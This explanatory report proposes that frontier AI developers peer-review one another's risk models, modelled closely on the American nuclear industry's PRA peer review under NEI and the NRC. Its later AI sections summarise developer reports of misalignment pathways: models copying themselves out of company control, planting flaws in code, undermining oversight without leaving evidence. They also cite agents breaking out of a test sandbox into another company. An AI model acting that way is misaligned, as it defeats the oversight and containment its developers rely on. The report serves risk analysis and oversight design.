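# Peer review of AI risk models by rival developers, on the model of nuclear utilities

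## Risk models, their peer review and the proposal for AI developers

In reciprocal peer review of AI risk models, companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) would lend staff to grade one another's estimates of how likely those systems are to cause serious harm and how large the harm would be. The idea comes from the American nuclear power industry. When a utility wants to support a request to its regulator with a quantitative risk model, it first has a team of outside specialists, including employees of other utilities, grade the model against a published standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can then focus on the parts the team marked as doubtful instead of doing a full review itself.

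### What a risk model calculates

The nuclear industry calls such a model a probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. A PRA lists accident scenarios and calculates how often to expect each one and how bad it would be. A scenario begins with an initiating event that disrupts the plant's normal operation, such as the loss of electricity from the grid. The analysts then consider each safeguard in turn, asking, for example, whether the emergency generator starts, whether the pump runs, and whether the operator opens the right valve in time. They assign a probability to each answer, and every sequence of answers ends in a safe shutdown or in some degree of damage.

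An invented scenario shows the arithmetic. Suppose the initiating event happens 0.1 times a year, so once in ten years on average. The main safeguard fails in 1 of every 1,000 demands, and its backup in 1 of every 100. Damage follows only if all three things go wrong together:

0.1 per year × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

This scenario would be expected once in a million years of operation. If the accident would do $10 billion of damage, the scenario adds $10,000 a year to the expected loss. A full PRA repeats the calculation for many scenarios and adds up the frequencies of those that end the same way. For a reactor, the usual totals are the frequency of core damage and the frequency of large early releases, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have had time to leave.

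The hard part is estimating the three numbers. The 0.01 is right only if the backup fails independently of the main safeguard. If both pumps draw power from the same switchboard, or the same crew has made the same mistake on both, a failure of one makes a failure of the other much more likely. If that chance is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the scenario becomes ten times as frequent, occurring once in 100,000 years. The initiating frequency is also open to argument. An analyst who looks only at the plant's own history might count one event in ten years and write 0.1, while a colleague who pools similar plants might find three events in a hundred reactor-years and write 0.03. The total also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of.

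A reader who sees only "one in a million" cannot detect any of this, so someone from outside has to examine the model. Practitioners take some of these choices seriously enough to repeat a peer review when they change. Under the American standard for PRAs, a new way of estimating human error or a new treatment of common-cause failure (the shared-switchboard problem) counts as an upgrade and calls for a new review, according to *External Hazards PRA Peer Review Process Guidelines* (2012) from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation.

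Peer reviewers can check a risk model in detail. EPRI's *Peer Review (Task 16)*, guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute on PRAs for earthquakes, has reviewers assess whether the study of ground shaking fits the site and whether the list of equipment is reasonable for a reactor of that design and age. They also judge whether the modellers' inspection on foot identified how equipment would fail. For a sample of components, they do their own calculations of fragility, the chance that a component breaks at a given strength of shaking.

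A good grade applies to the risk model rather than to the plant's safety, since a carefully built PRA may well report an uncomfortably high accident frequency. NEI's *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020) describes the benchmark as the "expectations of knowledgeable practitioners". Reviewers judge the model against good practice because no one can wait a million years to see whether its figures were right. Reviewers of an AI developer's estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened would have to do the same.

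### Who does what in the United States

The utility, called the host in the review procedure, builds the PRA and keeps it up to date. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) jointly write the technical standard, which divides good practice into numbered "supporting requirements". Reviewers grade the PRA against each one separately. NEI writes the review procedure. Owners' groups, which are associations of utilities with reactors from the same family of designs, and other industry organisations run the reviews.

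NEI's members include the companies that hold reactor licences, the plant designers and the large engineering firms, so the industry under review writes the rules of the review. The NRC provides an outside check by reading the standard and the procedure and deciding whether to endorse them. For existing types of reactor, it did so most recently in *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), known as Regulatory Guide 1.200. The agency accepted NEI's procedure in full and the ASME/ANS standard with exceptions and clarifications.

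The NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* describes an acceptable PRA as one that meets the agency staff's positions, follows an endorsed standard and has been through an endorsed peer review. At a meeting on revising the guide, NRC staff said the policy came from a Commission decision about two decades earlier to let peer review replace the staff's own review and approval of PRAs. The staff may still examine a model in depth, for example when a request is unusual or the methods are novel.

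Most of this is voluntary. A regulatory guide describes one way to satisfy the agency, and a utility may propose another. Federal rules do require holders of the newer combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, to have a PRA and upgrade it every four years. But the NRC notes that over two decades, utilities with operating reactors have used the guide mainly for things they chose to pursue, such as changes to their licences. A utility that asks to keep an emergency diesel generator out of service for longer than its licence allows needs only part of its PRA to be sound. To sort all the plant's equipment by importance to safety, it may need the complete model. In either case, the utility has a practical reason to have its model peer reviewed, because this eases the NRC's own review.

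### From NEI 00-02 to NEI 17-07

The review procedure is older than the standard. According to NEI's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Peer Review Process Guidance* (2006), the owners of boiling water reactors drew up a way to review a plant's PRA in 1997. It consisted of a tightly scheduled examination, 11 tables covering ten technical elements and the upkeep of the model, and a four-level grading scheme. NEI says Ed Burns of the consultancy Erin Engineering and Research had developed it under contract to General Electric's nuclear arm. The owners refined the process at three pilot plants and invited the NRC and the other owners' groups to attend.

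Those other groups, whose members run pressurised water reactors, adopted the process and added items for their own designs. NEI issued the result for the whole industry as NEI 00-02 (the first two digits of an NEI number give the year). NEI wanted the process to provide a uniform test of quality, shorten the NRC's review of each application, and give utilities a forum for sharing ideas and techniques.

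ASME then published its standard in April 2002, and a review under NEI 00-02 did not cover all of it. NEI responded with NEI 05-04, a procedure for follow-on reviews directly against the standard. The owners' groups and the reactor vendors General Electric, Framatome and Westinghouse prepared the first version, *Process for Performing Follow-on PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME PRA Standard* (2005). A year later NEI added a self-assessment to NEI 00-02, so that a utility could find which of the new requirements its old review had not covered.

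Two more procedures extended the method to other kinds of accident. NEI 07-12, which the NRC received as a draft in 2008, covers fires inside the plant. NEI 12-13, from 2012, covers earthquakes, high winds, floods and other external hazards. A utility with a full set of models then had four documents to consult for essentially one exercise. NEI merged them into NEI 17-07, which also explains how to close a finding by independently confirming that the host has repaired a defect the reviewers recorded.

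NRC staff made some sharp remarks about the merger. One stated aim of the reviews is to show, over time, where utilities treat the same issue differently. In the margin of a draft, the staff wrote that none of the peer review documents had a mechanism to collect and report such differences, and they wanted the aim deleted. Anderson (2018), a technical adviser at NEI, sent this draft back to the agency with revisions. NEI kept the same aim in the guidance for advanced reactors that it submitted in 2020. The staff's complaint would apply to AI companies too, because separate reviews don't produce a comparison unless someone is responsible for making one.

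The current peer review procedure for the light-water reactors that American utilities operate is Revision 2 of NEI 17-07, dated August 2019. The NRC endorses it in Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.200, which is still the latest revision in the agency's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list last updated in August 2025. NRC staff prepared a draft of Revision 4, *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), for a meeting with the agency's safety advisers, but warned that it was not an official position. ASME and ANS published a new edition of their risk assessment standard in May 2022, but Revision 3 is based on the 2009 edition, and in March 2025 the NRC was still planning the revision that would endorse the newer one.

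Advanced reactors, which are cooled by something other than ordinary water, have their own procedure, NEI 20-09, whose standing is more provisional. The NRC endorsed Revision 1 in a trial guide in March 2022, and the trial period ended in May 2024. The agency reissued the guide with minimal changes on 20 August 2026, in *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026). Comments close on 19 October 2026, and three more years of trial use follow.

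NEI took most of NEI 20-09 from NEI 17-07 because the review process is, in the NRC's words, "largely technology-neutral". That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use the process for AI. But both documents are about reactors, and reviewers of an advanced design can draw on decades of PRA practice on older reactors.

### The same arrangement among AI developers

In the AI proposal, the developer takes the utility's place as host. It might estimate how often people will try to use its model for a serious cyberattack, how often the model's refusal training will fail, how often its account monitoring will miss the attempt, and how much damage would follow. Staff from rival developers read the estimates and the supporting evidence, and grade them point by point against a shared written standard. Later the host's staff do the same for the rivals. The switchboard problem also applies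 here, since a disguised request that gets past the refusals may get past the monitoring for the same reason.

Peer review of a risk model differs from testing another company's AI model. A tester produces evidence about how the system behaves, for instance that refusals fail in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. A peer reviewer examines how the developer interpreted that evidence, since a company could run excellent tests and still base a poor estimate on them. The reviewer asks whether the test attempts resembled what a determined attacker would try, and whether the developer applied a figure from one setting to another where it no longer holds.

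A paid audit is closer to reciprocal review, since an auditor may well examine the same risk estimate. In an audit, the developer hires a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that reviews safety claims or tests models but trains no frontier model of its own and is not reviewed in turn. Under reciprocal review, every reviewer works for a developer that is also reviewed. The reviewers therefore do the same work every day as the people they review, and each has an interest in how strict the reviews are.

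Another well-known form of mutual scrutiny in the nuclear industry is the plant evaluation by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. Its teams judge how well a plant's people operate and maintain it, whereas a PRA team reviews a model of what could go wrong. INPO's only role in the early history of the PRA reviews was as one of the guests that the boiling water reactor owners invited to their pilots. An AI counterpart to INPO would visit a developer and watch how its staff handle security or respond to an incident. It could find the staff exemplary without assessing whether the company's risk figure is wrong by a factor of ten.

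Researchers have already explored the broader idea that AI companies might learn from the nuclear industry's voluntary schemes. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and turn them into five recommendations for AI industry consortia and two for national regulators. They have in mind the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of frontier AI companies, and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. They argue for such initiatives because these can draw on the AI companies' own expertise and resources, and the same reasoning supports using those companies' staff as reviewers.

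The Forum seems the natural candidate for the role that owners' groups play in the nuclear system. Someone would still have to write the technical standard, and someone would have to make decisions that depend on the grades. An owners' group could offer its members easier dealings with the NRC in return for opening their models. An AI consortium would need to offer something comparable. NEI counted the exchange of techniques as a benefit for utilities, but such an exchange is more delicate between AI companies, which compete on their techniques.

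## How a nuclear peer review proceeds

A utility that wants a review asks its owners' group or another organising body to arrange one. The organiser replies with a planning letter. In the sample letter attached to NEI 20-09, the organiser lists dates and documents and asks the utility to name employees who will be available to review other plants in return, and when.

Most of the detail below comes from the first version of NEI 20-09, the procedure for advanced reactors, which NEI sent to the NRC in June 2020. According to slides by NRC staff, NEI issued a later version in May 2021, so some of the wording may have changed. For NEI 17-07, the procedure for existing plants, a draft from December 2018 shows where the NRC and the industry disagreed. Some disagreements remained near the end of drafting, when Anderson sent the NRC the July 2019 text of Revision 2 with a summary of a few staff comments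 that NEI had not adopted as written.

### Before the visit

The host decides what the team will examine. It can ask for a review of the whole PRA for one kind of hazard, such as fire, or of a single technical element, such as the analysis of human error. After a small change to the model, the review may cover only the few supporting requirements that the change affects. NEI expects a utility with models for several hazards to hold a separate review for each, generally with a different team.

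The host's staff then grade their own model against every supporting requirement in scope, recording each grade, their reasons for it, and the document and section that contain the evidence. These references give the reviewers a "road map"; without it, they would spend much of their time on site searching through files. NEI tells hosts not to request a review until they have finished this self-assessment, and a representative of the organising body decides whether each host is ready.

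The self-assessment also lets the host repair defects before anyone else sees them. This serves the purpose of the exercise, which is a sound model, and the host's own analysts are likely to know where theirs is weak. The reviewers start from the self-assessment, examine the evidence and assign their own grades. They can ask for any other document they think relevant.

NEI estimates that a review takes the host 11 to 15 person-weeks if its documentation is good, including three or four for the self-assessment. The estimate doesn't include fixing any problems the reviewers find. A host with poor records will need longer, because its staff may have to work out what an earlier analyst did or repeat the analysis.

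At least four weeks before the visit, the host sends the reviewers a package that includes the self-assessment, a summary of the PRA, and any known weaknesses in the documentation. For an unfamiliar type of reactor, the host also explains how the design's approach to safety affects the model, and the reviewers receive training in the technology. The host can restrict secret material to controlled settings, such as dedicated computers on site.

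The reviewers do much of their work at this stage. For a PRA covering one hazard, they may read for up to four weeks and telephone the host with questions. If the material is inadequate, the team leader can postpone the visit or cancel the review.

### The week on site and the report

The visit normally lasts a week. In the sample agenda from NEI, the reviewers meet on Sunday evening to go over the process and calibrate their grading. On Monday morning, the host's analysts present the model, and in the afternoon some of the reviewers walk through the plant to compare it with what they have read. They might check that the sprinklers and flood barriers are where the analysts assumed. The team reviews the technical elements in detail from Monday to Friday.

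During the week, the reviewers may ask for a sensitivity run, in which the host's staff change an assumption in the computer model and recalculate the result. In the invented scenario from the previous section, a change to the backup's failure probability made the accident ten times as frequent. From a run like that, the reviewers would learn that the backup's independence matters a great deal, so they should look closely at the evidence for it. They can also watch how the host's analysts use the model. NEI notes that the numerical results may have limited relevance.

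The reviewers also examine how the host keeps the model up to date, because even an excellent PRA loses its value if it doesn't reflect changes to the plant.

In a daily debrief, the team tells the host what concerns it has and what information it still needs, so the host can clear up misunderstandings before the team records them as defects. One of the host's employees may sit with the reviewers to answer questions, but leaves the room when they hold a consensus session to settle the grades. NEI advises against debating the grades with the host outside the daily debriefs.

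On the last day, the team presents its preliminary results to the host's analysts and managers at a closeout meeting. It hands over its draft observations and a list of any open questions. After that, the reviewers may pursue only those questions, even if they think of a new problem. This rule gives the host a definite end to the review, but the review misses some late insights.

After the visit, the host gets one round of comments on the draft report, in which it can correct facts or argue that the team has misread the standard. A defect stays in the report even if the host promises to repair it, because the team grades the model as it stood at the time of the review. NEI makes an exception for minor problems, such as a simple calculation error or a missing reference. If the host corrects one of these before the report is final and formally updates its documents, the team may meet again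 and reconsider.

A dispute about what a requirement means goes to ASME, one of the standard's two publishers, as a formal inquiry. NEI recommends that the host submit it, because the review team disbands after the review. Later teams take ASME's answer into account, so a dispute at one plant can clarify the standard for all plants.

Every member of the team signs the final report. It gives a grade for each requirement and the reason for that grade, describes the defects and the treatment of uncertainty, and includes the reviewers' CVs and statements of independence. It may explain what the host would have to do to earn a higher grade. The report generally belongs to the host, although the organiser may keep a copy to compile statistics and lessons for later reviews. If AI companies adopted the same rule, outsiders would see a full report only if the developer chose to release it or a regulator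 demanded it.

### How reviewers grade a requirement

For each supporting requirement, the team assigns capability category I, II or III, or marks the requirement "not met". A higher category means that the model can support more demanding uses. NEI illustrates the scale with fire modelling:

| Grade | How the host might have estimated fire damage in the areas that matter most |
|---|---|
| Category III | Detailed modelling of each ignition source |
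| Category II | Detailed modelling of a group of ignition sources |
| Category I | A bounding assumption, for example that any fire destroys everything in the room |
| Not met | Possible if the host used an assumption that understates the damage, depending on the effect |

A bounding assumption is deliberately pessimistic. It saves the analysts work and gives a figure that is too high, which is safe enough for some purposes but can mislead anyone trying to rank the plant's weak points.

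The grade depends on which areas the host analysed in detail. Suppose a plant has 40 fire areas, of which five account for most of the fire risk. If the analysts modelled those five in detail and used bounding assumptions for the other 35, NEI would still expect category II or III. If they used a bounding assumption for even one of the five, the likely grade is category I. If the grade were an average across all areas, a host could raise it by refining analyses that hardly affect the total risk.

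Category I is a passing grade. A host may ask the team to review particular requirements only against Category I, and the team then does not have to record a defect merely because the model does not meet a higher category. But the host must disclose those requirements when it uses the PRA in an application to the NRC.

Reviewers can mark a requirement "not met" only if a preponderance of evidence shows that the host failed to meet it, a test NEI takes from the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200. If the host did the work properly for most systems and the exceptions look like oversights, it has met the requirement, although the reviewers still record the exceptions. A systematic failure, such as never defining where one component ends and the next begins, means the requirement is not met. A host that calculated the earthquake resistance of all its equipment except one item could still get category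 II, along with an instruction to do the missing calculation.

This leaves a lot to judgement. NEI expects some subjectivity and notes that the requirements are intentionally open to interpretation. Its draft of NEI 17-07 listed an "anticipated evolving level of consistency from review to review" among the benefits. In the copy that Anderson (2018) returned to NEI, NRC staff commented in the margin that if this was still only an anticipation after almost 20 years, perhaps something was fundamentally wrong. The phrase does not appear in NEI 20-09.

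### Sampling, and what happens to the numbers

Reviewers look over the whole model rather than checking every calculation, then look more closely wherever something raises doubts. They continue until they have seen enough to agree on a grade for each requirement.

Suppose a PRA contains 200 failure-rate calculations and the reviewers check ten at random. If half of the 200 are wrong, the chance that all ten are correct is less than 1 in 1,000. If only one in 20 is wrong, the chance is about 60 percent. Such a sample would almost certainly expose a systematic failure but could easily miss an isolated error, even a serious one. Real reviewers do better because they choose what to check and can use a sensitivity run to find the calculations that matter. But a good grade is much better evidence of sound practice than of an error-free model.

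The NRC and NEI disagreed about how far sampling may go. In the margin of the same draft, NRC staff objected that NEI implied in numerous places that reviewers could skip some requirements entirely. Anderson replied that NEI could not edit one of the disputed passages because it was a direct quotation from the ASME/ANS standard. Elsewhere, though, the draft clearly required the team in a full review to either review each requirement or document that it does not apply.

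The regulator had already addressed the problem in its guide. A table of NRC staff positions on a website of Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre, covers the guide's 2009 and 2020 versions. Under both, reviewers need not check every part of a PRA against every requirement, but they must see enough to reach consensus on each requirement that applies, and list the ones they reviewed. The staff did not want the review to become solely an audit against the standard, so they added that reviewers must judge whether the host's assumptions are appropriate.

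Reviewers spend less effort on whether a particular probability is correct. According to NEI, the review sheets do not prescribe probabilities or frequencies. They would not be used to decide, for example, whether the initiating event in the earlier scenario happens 0.1 or 0.03 times a year. Reviewers would ask whether the host had a good reason for its choice of data, applied the method correctly, and accounted for the uncertainty.

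Reviewers can still object to a number. NEI wants them to consider whether the results are reasonable and to record any error that significantly affects the calculated risk. Where possible, a reviewer who criticises part of the model should cite a generally accepted reference. Reviewers of AI risk models would often have no such reference, so they would have to rely even more on judging the method. Two developers could then earn the same grades for similar methods and still publish very different estimates of the same danger.

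### Findings and other observations

Besides assigning grades, the reviewers write up each problem on a form so that the host knows what to repair. They identify the requirement, describe the issue, explain its importance and propose a solution. NEI calls these entries "facts and observations" and divides them into four kinds.

A finding is a defect that the host must address for the model to be technically adequate. For example, ignoring the shared-switchboard problem in a PRA would be a finding if correcting the mistake would noticeably change the estimated risk. NEI expects a finding for every requirement marked "not met", and for any requirement that reached only category I when the host wanted category II. The team can also record a finding against a requirement with a good grade, so a reader who looks only at the grades may miss a serious defect.

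A suggestion is an improvement the host may ignore without appreciably affecting the results. For example, reviewers might propose replacing an accepted model with one that other utilities use more widely, or point out an editorial error.

A best practice is something other utilities would want to copy. For instance, a host might link every number in its model to the calculation behind it, so that a reviewer can trace any result in minutes.

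The team records an unreviewed analysis method when it lacks the time or expertise to judge a technique. This could happen if the host adopted a new way of estimating how fire spreads without telling the reviewers in advance. A separate body of experts must then examine the method, and a further peer review limited to that topic must resolve the observation. Without this option, the reviewers would have to guess at a grade or leave the gap unmentioned. Reviewers of AI risk models would probably use this option often, at least in the early years, because few methods for estimating AI risk are established.

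### Agreement and dissent

Two or three reviewers work on each technical element and then present their views to the whole team. NEI wants the final grades to reflect everyone's judgement, but its rules on consensus are not entirely consistent. Section 6.8 of NEI 20-09 defines consensus as the agreement of a majority, while Section 7.2 requires all reviewers to agree. The passage on preparing the preliminary results refers instead to a consensus of the members with enough expertise in the matter.

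Both sections let a reviewer who disagrees put the dissent on record. The team adds it as a note to the requirement and includes it in an appendix to the report, along with any alternative the reviewer recommends. The dissent is only for the host's information, and the team is not supposed to classify it as a finding, so the host has no duty to resolve it.

NEI wants teams to use this option only in the most exceptional situations because dissent is "highly undesirable" from the host's perspective. A host that has spent staff time on a review would understandably prefer a clear result. But the NRC might learn more from a split vote than from several unanimous ones, since disagreement among specialists suggests that the answer depends on a contestable judgement. A team under pressure to agree may also drop a valid objection that only one member understands.

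An AI procedure would need a single voting rule. Recording disagreement would also be more important than in nuclear reviews, because AI specialists differ widely on how likely catastrophic harm is and on what would count as evidence. Unanimous grades on these questions might mean only that the reviewers had chosen wording vague enough for everyone to sign.

### Closing a finding

For years, utilities had no explicit procedure for showing that they had repaired a defect. A 2014 summary by an NRC working group describes problems in the utilities' explanations. Some did not fully describe the finding, and others noted only that the utility disagreed with the reviewers. Some dealt with the example in the report without checking whether the same mistake occurred elsewhere. The NRC had sometimes accepted a completely new peer review as proof that the earlier findings no longer applied.

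NEI (2017) sent the NRC the final text of an appendix on closing findings in February, and the later procedures include a version of it. Under NEI 20-09, a host can still commission a new peer review, which closes all earlier findings within its scope once the report is out. The new team grades the current model from scratch, so it does not have to check the old findings one by one. The host can also ask the NRC to review its repairs.

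The remaining option is an independent assessment, a smaller review that covers only the findings. At least two weeks before the visit, the host supplies the exact wording of each finding and an explanation of how it fixed the problem. Two qualified assessors normally examine each finding, although one may close a finding that relates to only one requirement. Assessors may work for the host or have served on the original review team, provided they are independent of the PRA work they are assessing.

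The assessors check that the host has updated both the model and its documentation. If the finding identified an error, they also sample the rest of the model to see whether the same error appears elsewhere. This addresses the weakness the NRC had noticed in utilities' own explanations. The assessors then decide by consensus whether the finding is closed, partially closed or open. A partially closed finding counts as open for licensing purposes.

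An independent assessment cannot produce new findings. If an assessor notices another problem, the team tells the host, which is supposed to investigate. The team also mentions the problem in its report if it is significant. The problem still has no formal status, so nobody has to confirm later that the host dealt with it.

Once a finding is closed, the host utility no longer has to explain it in applications to the NRC, though the agency can still ask about it in an audit. This saves work on every later application, so the utility has a reason to finish the repairs. AI companies would need a comparable reward, since a developer that gains nothing by closing a finding may leave it open indefinitely.

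### When the model changes

The grades from a PRA peer review stand until the host substantially changes the PRA. An ordinary update, such as adding another year of failure records, does not generally call for another review. An upgrade, such as a new way of estimating human error, calls for a follow-on review of only the requirements it affects.

It is hard to tell a new method from ordinary maintenance. In the Sandia table, NRC staff explain that a method is "new" if it is new to the particular PRA. A technique that every other utility has used for years therefore still counts as new when a host first adopts it, because the host's analysts may apply it badly. Repeating an old calculation with the same computer code is ordinary maintenance only if the analysts follow the same guidance and make no new assumptions.

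A change to a PRA can have wide effects even if it introduces no new method. If a utility redefines "core damage", for instance, it may also change how many pumps must work to prevent it, which can change the outcome of many accident sequences. NRC staff want a focused review of such a change if it significantly alters what the PRA shows about risk, by which they mean that it could change a decision based on the PRA.

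That test could also apply to AI. Frontier developers release models so often that a full review of every release would be impractical, and many updates would barely change the risk estimate. A developer could keep its existing grades until it changed how it estimates risk or until the new result might affect a decision, such as whether to release the system. Someone outside the company would have to check how the developer applied the test, because it would save time by classing every change as minor.

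### Newly developed methods

Reviewers normally compare the host's work with accepted practice, but they cannot do this when the host has invented a method or fundamentally changed an established one. Franovich, an NRC official, told the agency's safety advisers that the treatment of such methods was the reason for revising Regulatory Guide 1.200. The PWR Owners Group's *Newly Developed Method Requirements and Peer Review* (2019) had set out the industry's requirements for them, and the NRC based some definitions in the revised guide on a later version.

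The host must tell the team about a new method in advance. It has to explain the technical basis, where the method came from, who has used it and who has already reviewed it. NEI then applies stricter rules than usual:

- Reviewers may not be authors or co-authors of the method, and neither may their immediate supervisors.
- One reviewer is not enough, although a single expert may review an ordinary technical element.
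- The team examines the supporting evidence in more detail than a sample would allow, and compares the method with operating experience where it can.

The reviewers assess a new method separately from the host's use of it, because a sound method can give meaningless results in the wrong setting. A utility may not use a new method in a PRA that supports a licensing application if the reviewers judge the method unacceptable or if any finding about it remains open. For an established method, by contrast, the utility has to report and explain any open finding. Only the owner or developer of a new method can seek closure of findings about it.

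The NRC receives the part of the report about the method, without confidential or plant-specific information. The team's approval gives the NRC a technical assessment to start from, but it does not count as NRC approval.

NEI also allows a team to review a new method on its own, before anyone uses it in a PRA. The method's developer then takes the host's place. Once the method has passed, other utilities can adopt it, and their reviewers only need to check that each utility has applied it properly. AI companies could do the same with, say, a shared method for estimating how often attackers get past a model's refusals. One thorough review would then serve several companies, and the teams that later visited each company could concentrate on the test data and assumptions it used with the method.

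## What AI reviewers would have to grade

A nuclear review team starts with a finished model full of frequencies and failure probabilities. Judging from what frontier AI companies had published by November 2026, a team visiting one of them would find far fewer numbers. Twelve companies have policies on what to do if their systems develop certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes regular reports that rate the danger in words. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has begun to write structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue.

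### Thresholds, ratings and arguments

The policies are usually called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* surveys the twelve examples. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches that threshold. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

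A capability threshold shows how bad things could get and when the company will act, but not whether to expect the harm once in ten years or once in a million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could fill that gap. The company would first state the highest probability of a given harm that it will accept. It would then pick a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, and a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the share of attacks that its monitoring catches. A risk model would connect the two by showing why a system with that score, behind safeguards that good, stays within the accepted risk. Without a risk model, nobody can tell whether the company put its threshold in the right place.

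Anthropic has gone further than a framework. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the current version of its safety policy, and the company plans a new one every three to six months. It considers safeguards as well as capabilities and covers every model the company runs, including those it uses only internally. Its overall ratings are verbal:

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
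|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and so speeds up dangerous technology | Very low |
| People with limited resources make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make novel ones | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

A reviewer can't check whether "very low" is correct without knowing if it means one in a thousand or one in a million. The event also needs a definition. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, which is a much higher bar than OpenAI's severe harm. In its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI adopts the definitions in Californian and European law. Nuclear utilities avoid this problem because they all calculate the frequency of the same two end states, core damage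 and large early release. AI developers would have to agree on their own end states before reviewers could compare grades across companies.

For each risk, Anthropic also assesses both how much its systems add to the risk other developers' systems already pose and what the total risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. A reviewer would need to grade both assessments, because a company could truthfully report a tiny added risk while the industry's total risk is alarming.

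The second report came out in August 2026 and is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, is structured like a PRA. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model that copies itself out of the company's control or plants flaws in code to help a later model. It then divides the expected harm into terms, and each term into factors to multiply. But most of the values are phrases such as "low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied.

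Reviewers could still examine the structure, asking whether eight pathways are enough and whether the terms are independent. Much of the argument depends on one claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is false, Anthropic would have reason to raise several of its "low" terms at once, because they all rely on it.

OpenAI is moving towards safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by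 trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

OpenAI's guidelines include a small internal peer review. According to a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report. The training team must respond before senior leaders decide, and any of those leaders can veto the run. The dissenter therefore has more weight than in a nuclear review, where the host can ignore a minority opinion, but is an OpenAI employee rather than an outside reviewer.

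In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases and organises its protections in four layers, so that others help if one fails. Reviewers would treat these layers like the safeguards in a reactor. OpenAI writes that its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and that this showed why it should not rely only on sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated computer environment). A reviewer would ask whether a model that could escape the sandbox would also be better at hiding from monitoring.

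Most risk models with explicit probabilities have come from outside the AI developers. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the Stelling assessment, has published models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that break an attack into steps and estimate how likely each step is to succeed with and without AI. A reviewer trained on PRAs would recognise this structure, although many of the inputs are expert judgement.

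### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve frameworks with risk management practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and gave a supporting quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

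They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that had adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve on every criterion. It was 51 percent overall, but it varied a lot by subject:

| Part of risk management | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment of risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 28% | 17% |

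This matters for reciprocal review because one of its supposed benefits is that companies learn from one another. On governance, a typical company could more than triple its score by copying what some rival already does. But a peer reviewer of a risk model would mostly grade risk analysis, where even a company that copied every rival's best practice would score only 28 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that analyzing frontier AI risk may need practices that are still being developed.

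Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they had written down a commitment. The scores are weak evidence of how good the commitment is or whether staff carry it out, and they can miss careful analysis that a company has never published. Reviewers with access to the company's internal documents could check all three.

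### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In one large published exercise, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models in June and early July 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise.

The Anthropic team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini through OpenAI's developer API, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. Each company relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other. The team had no access to the OpenAI models' private reasoning. It also had to leave out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because o3-pro did not work with the interface that the team's tools best supported.

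A version of Claude posed as users and built unusual scenarios around the model under test, which was the most laborious part of the exercise. Anthropic calculated the main scores by averaging results from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations, usually without seeing which model it was judging.

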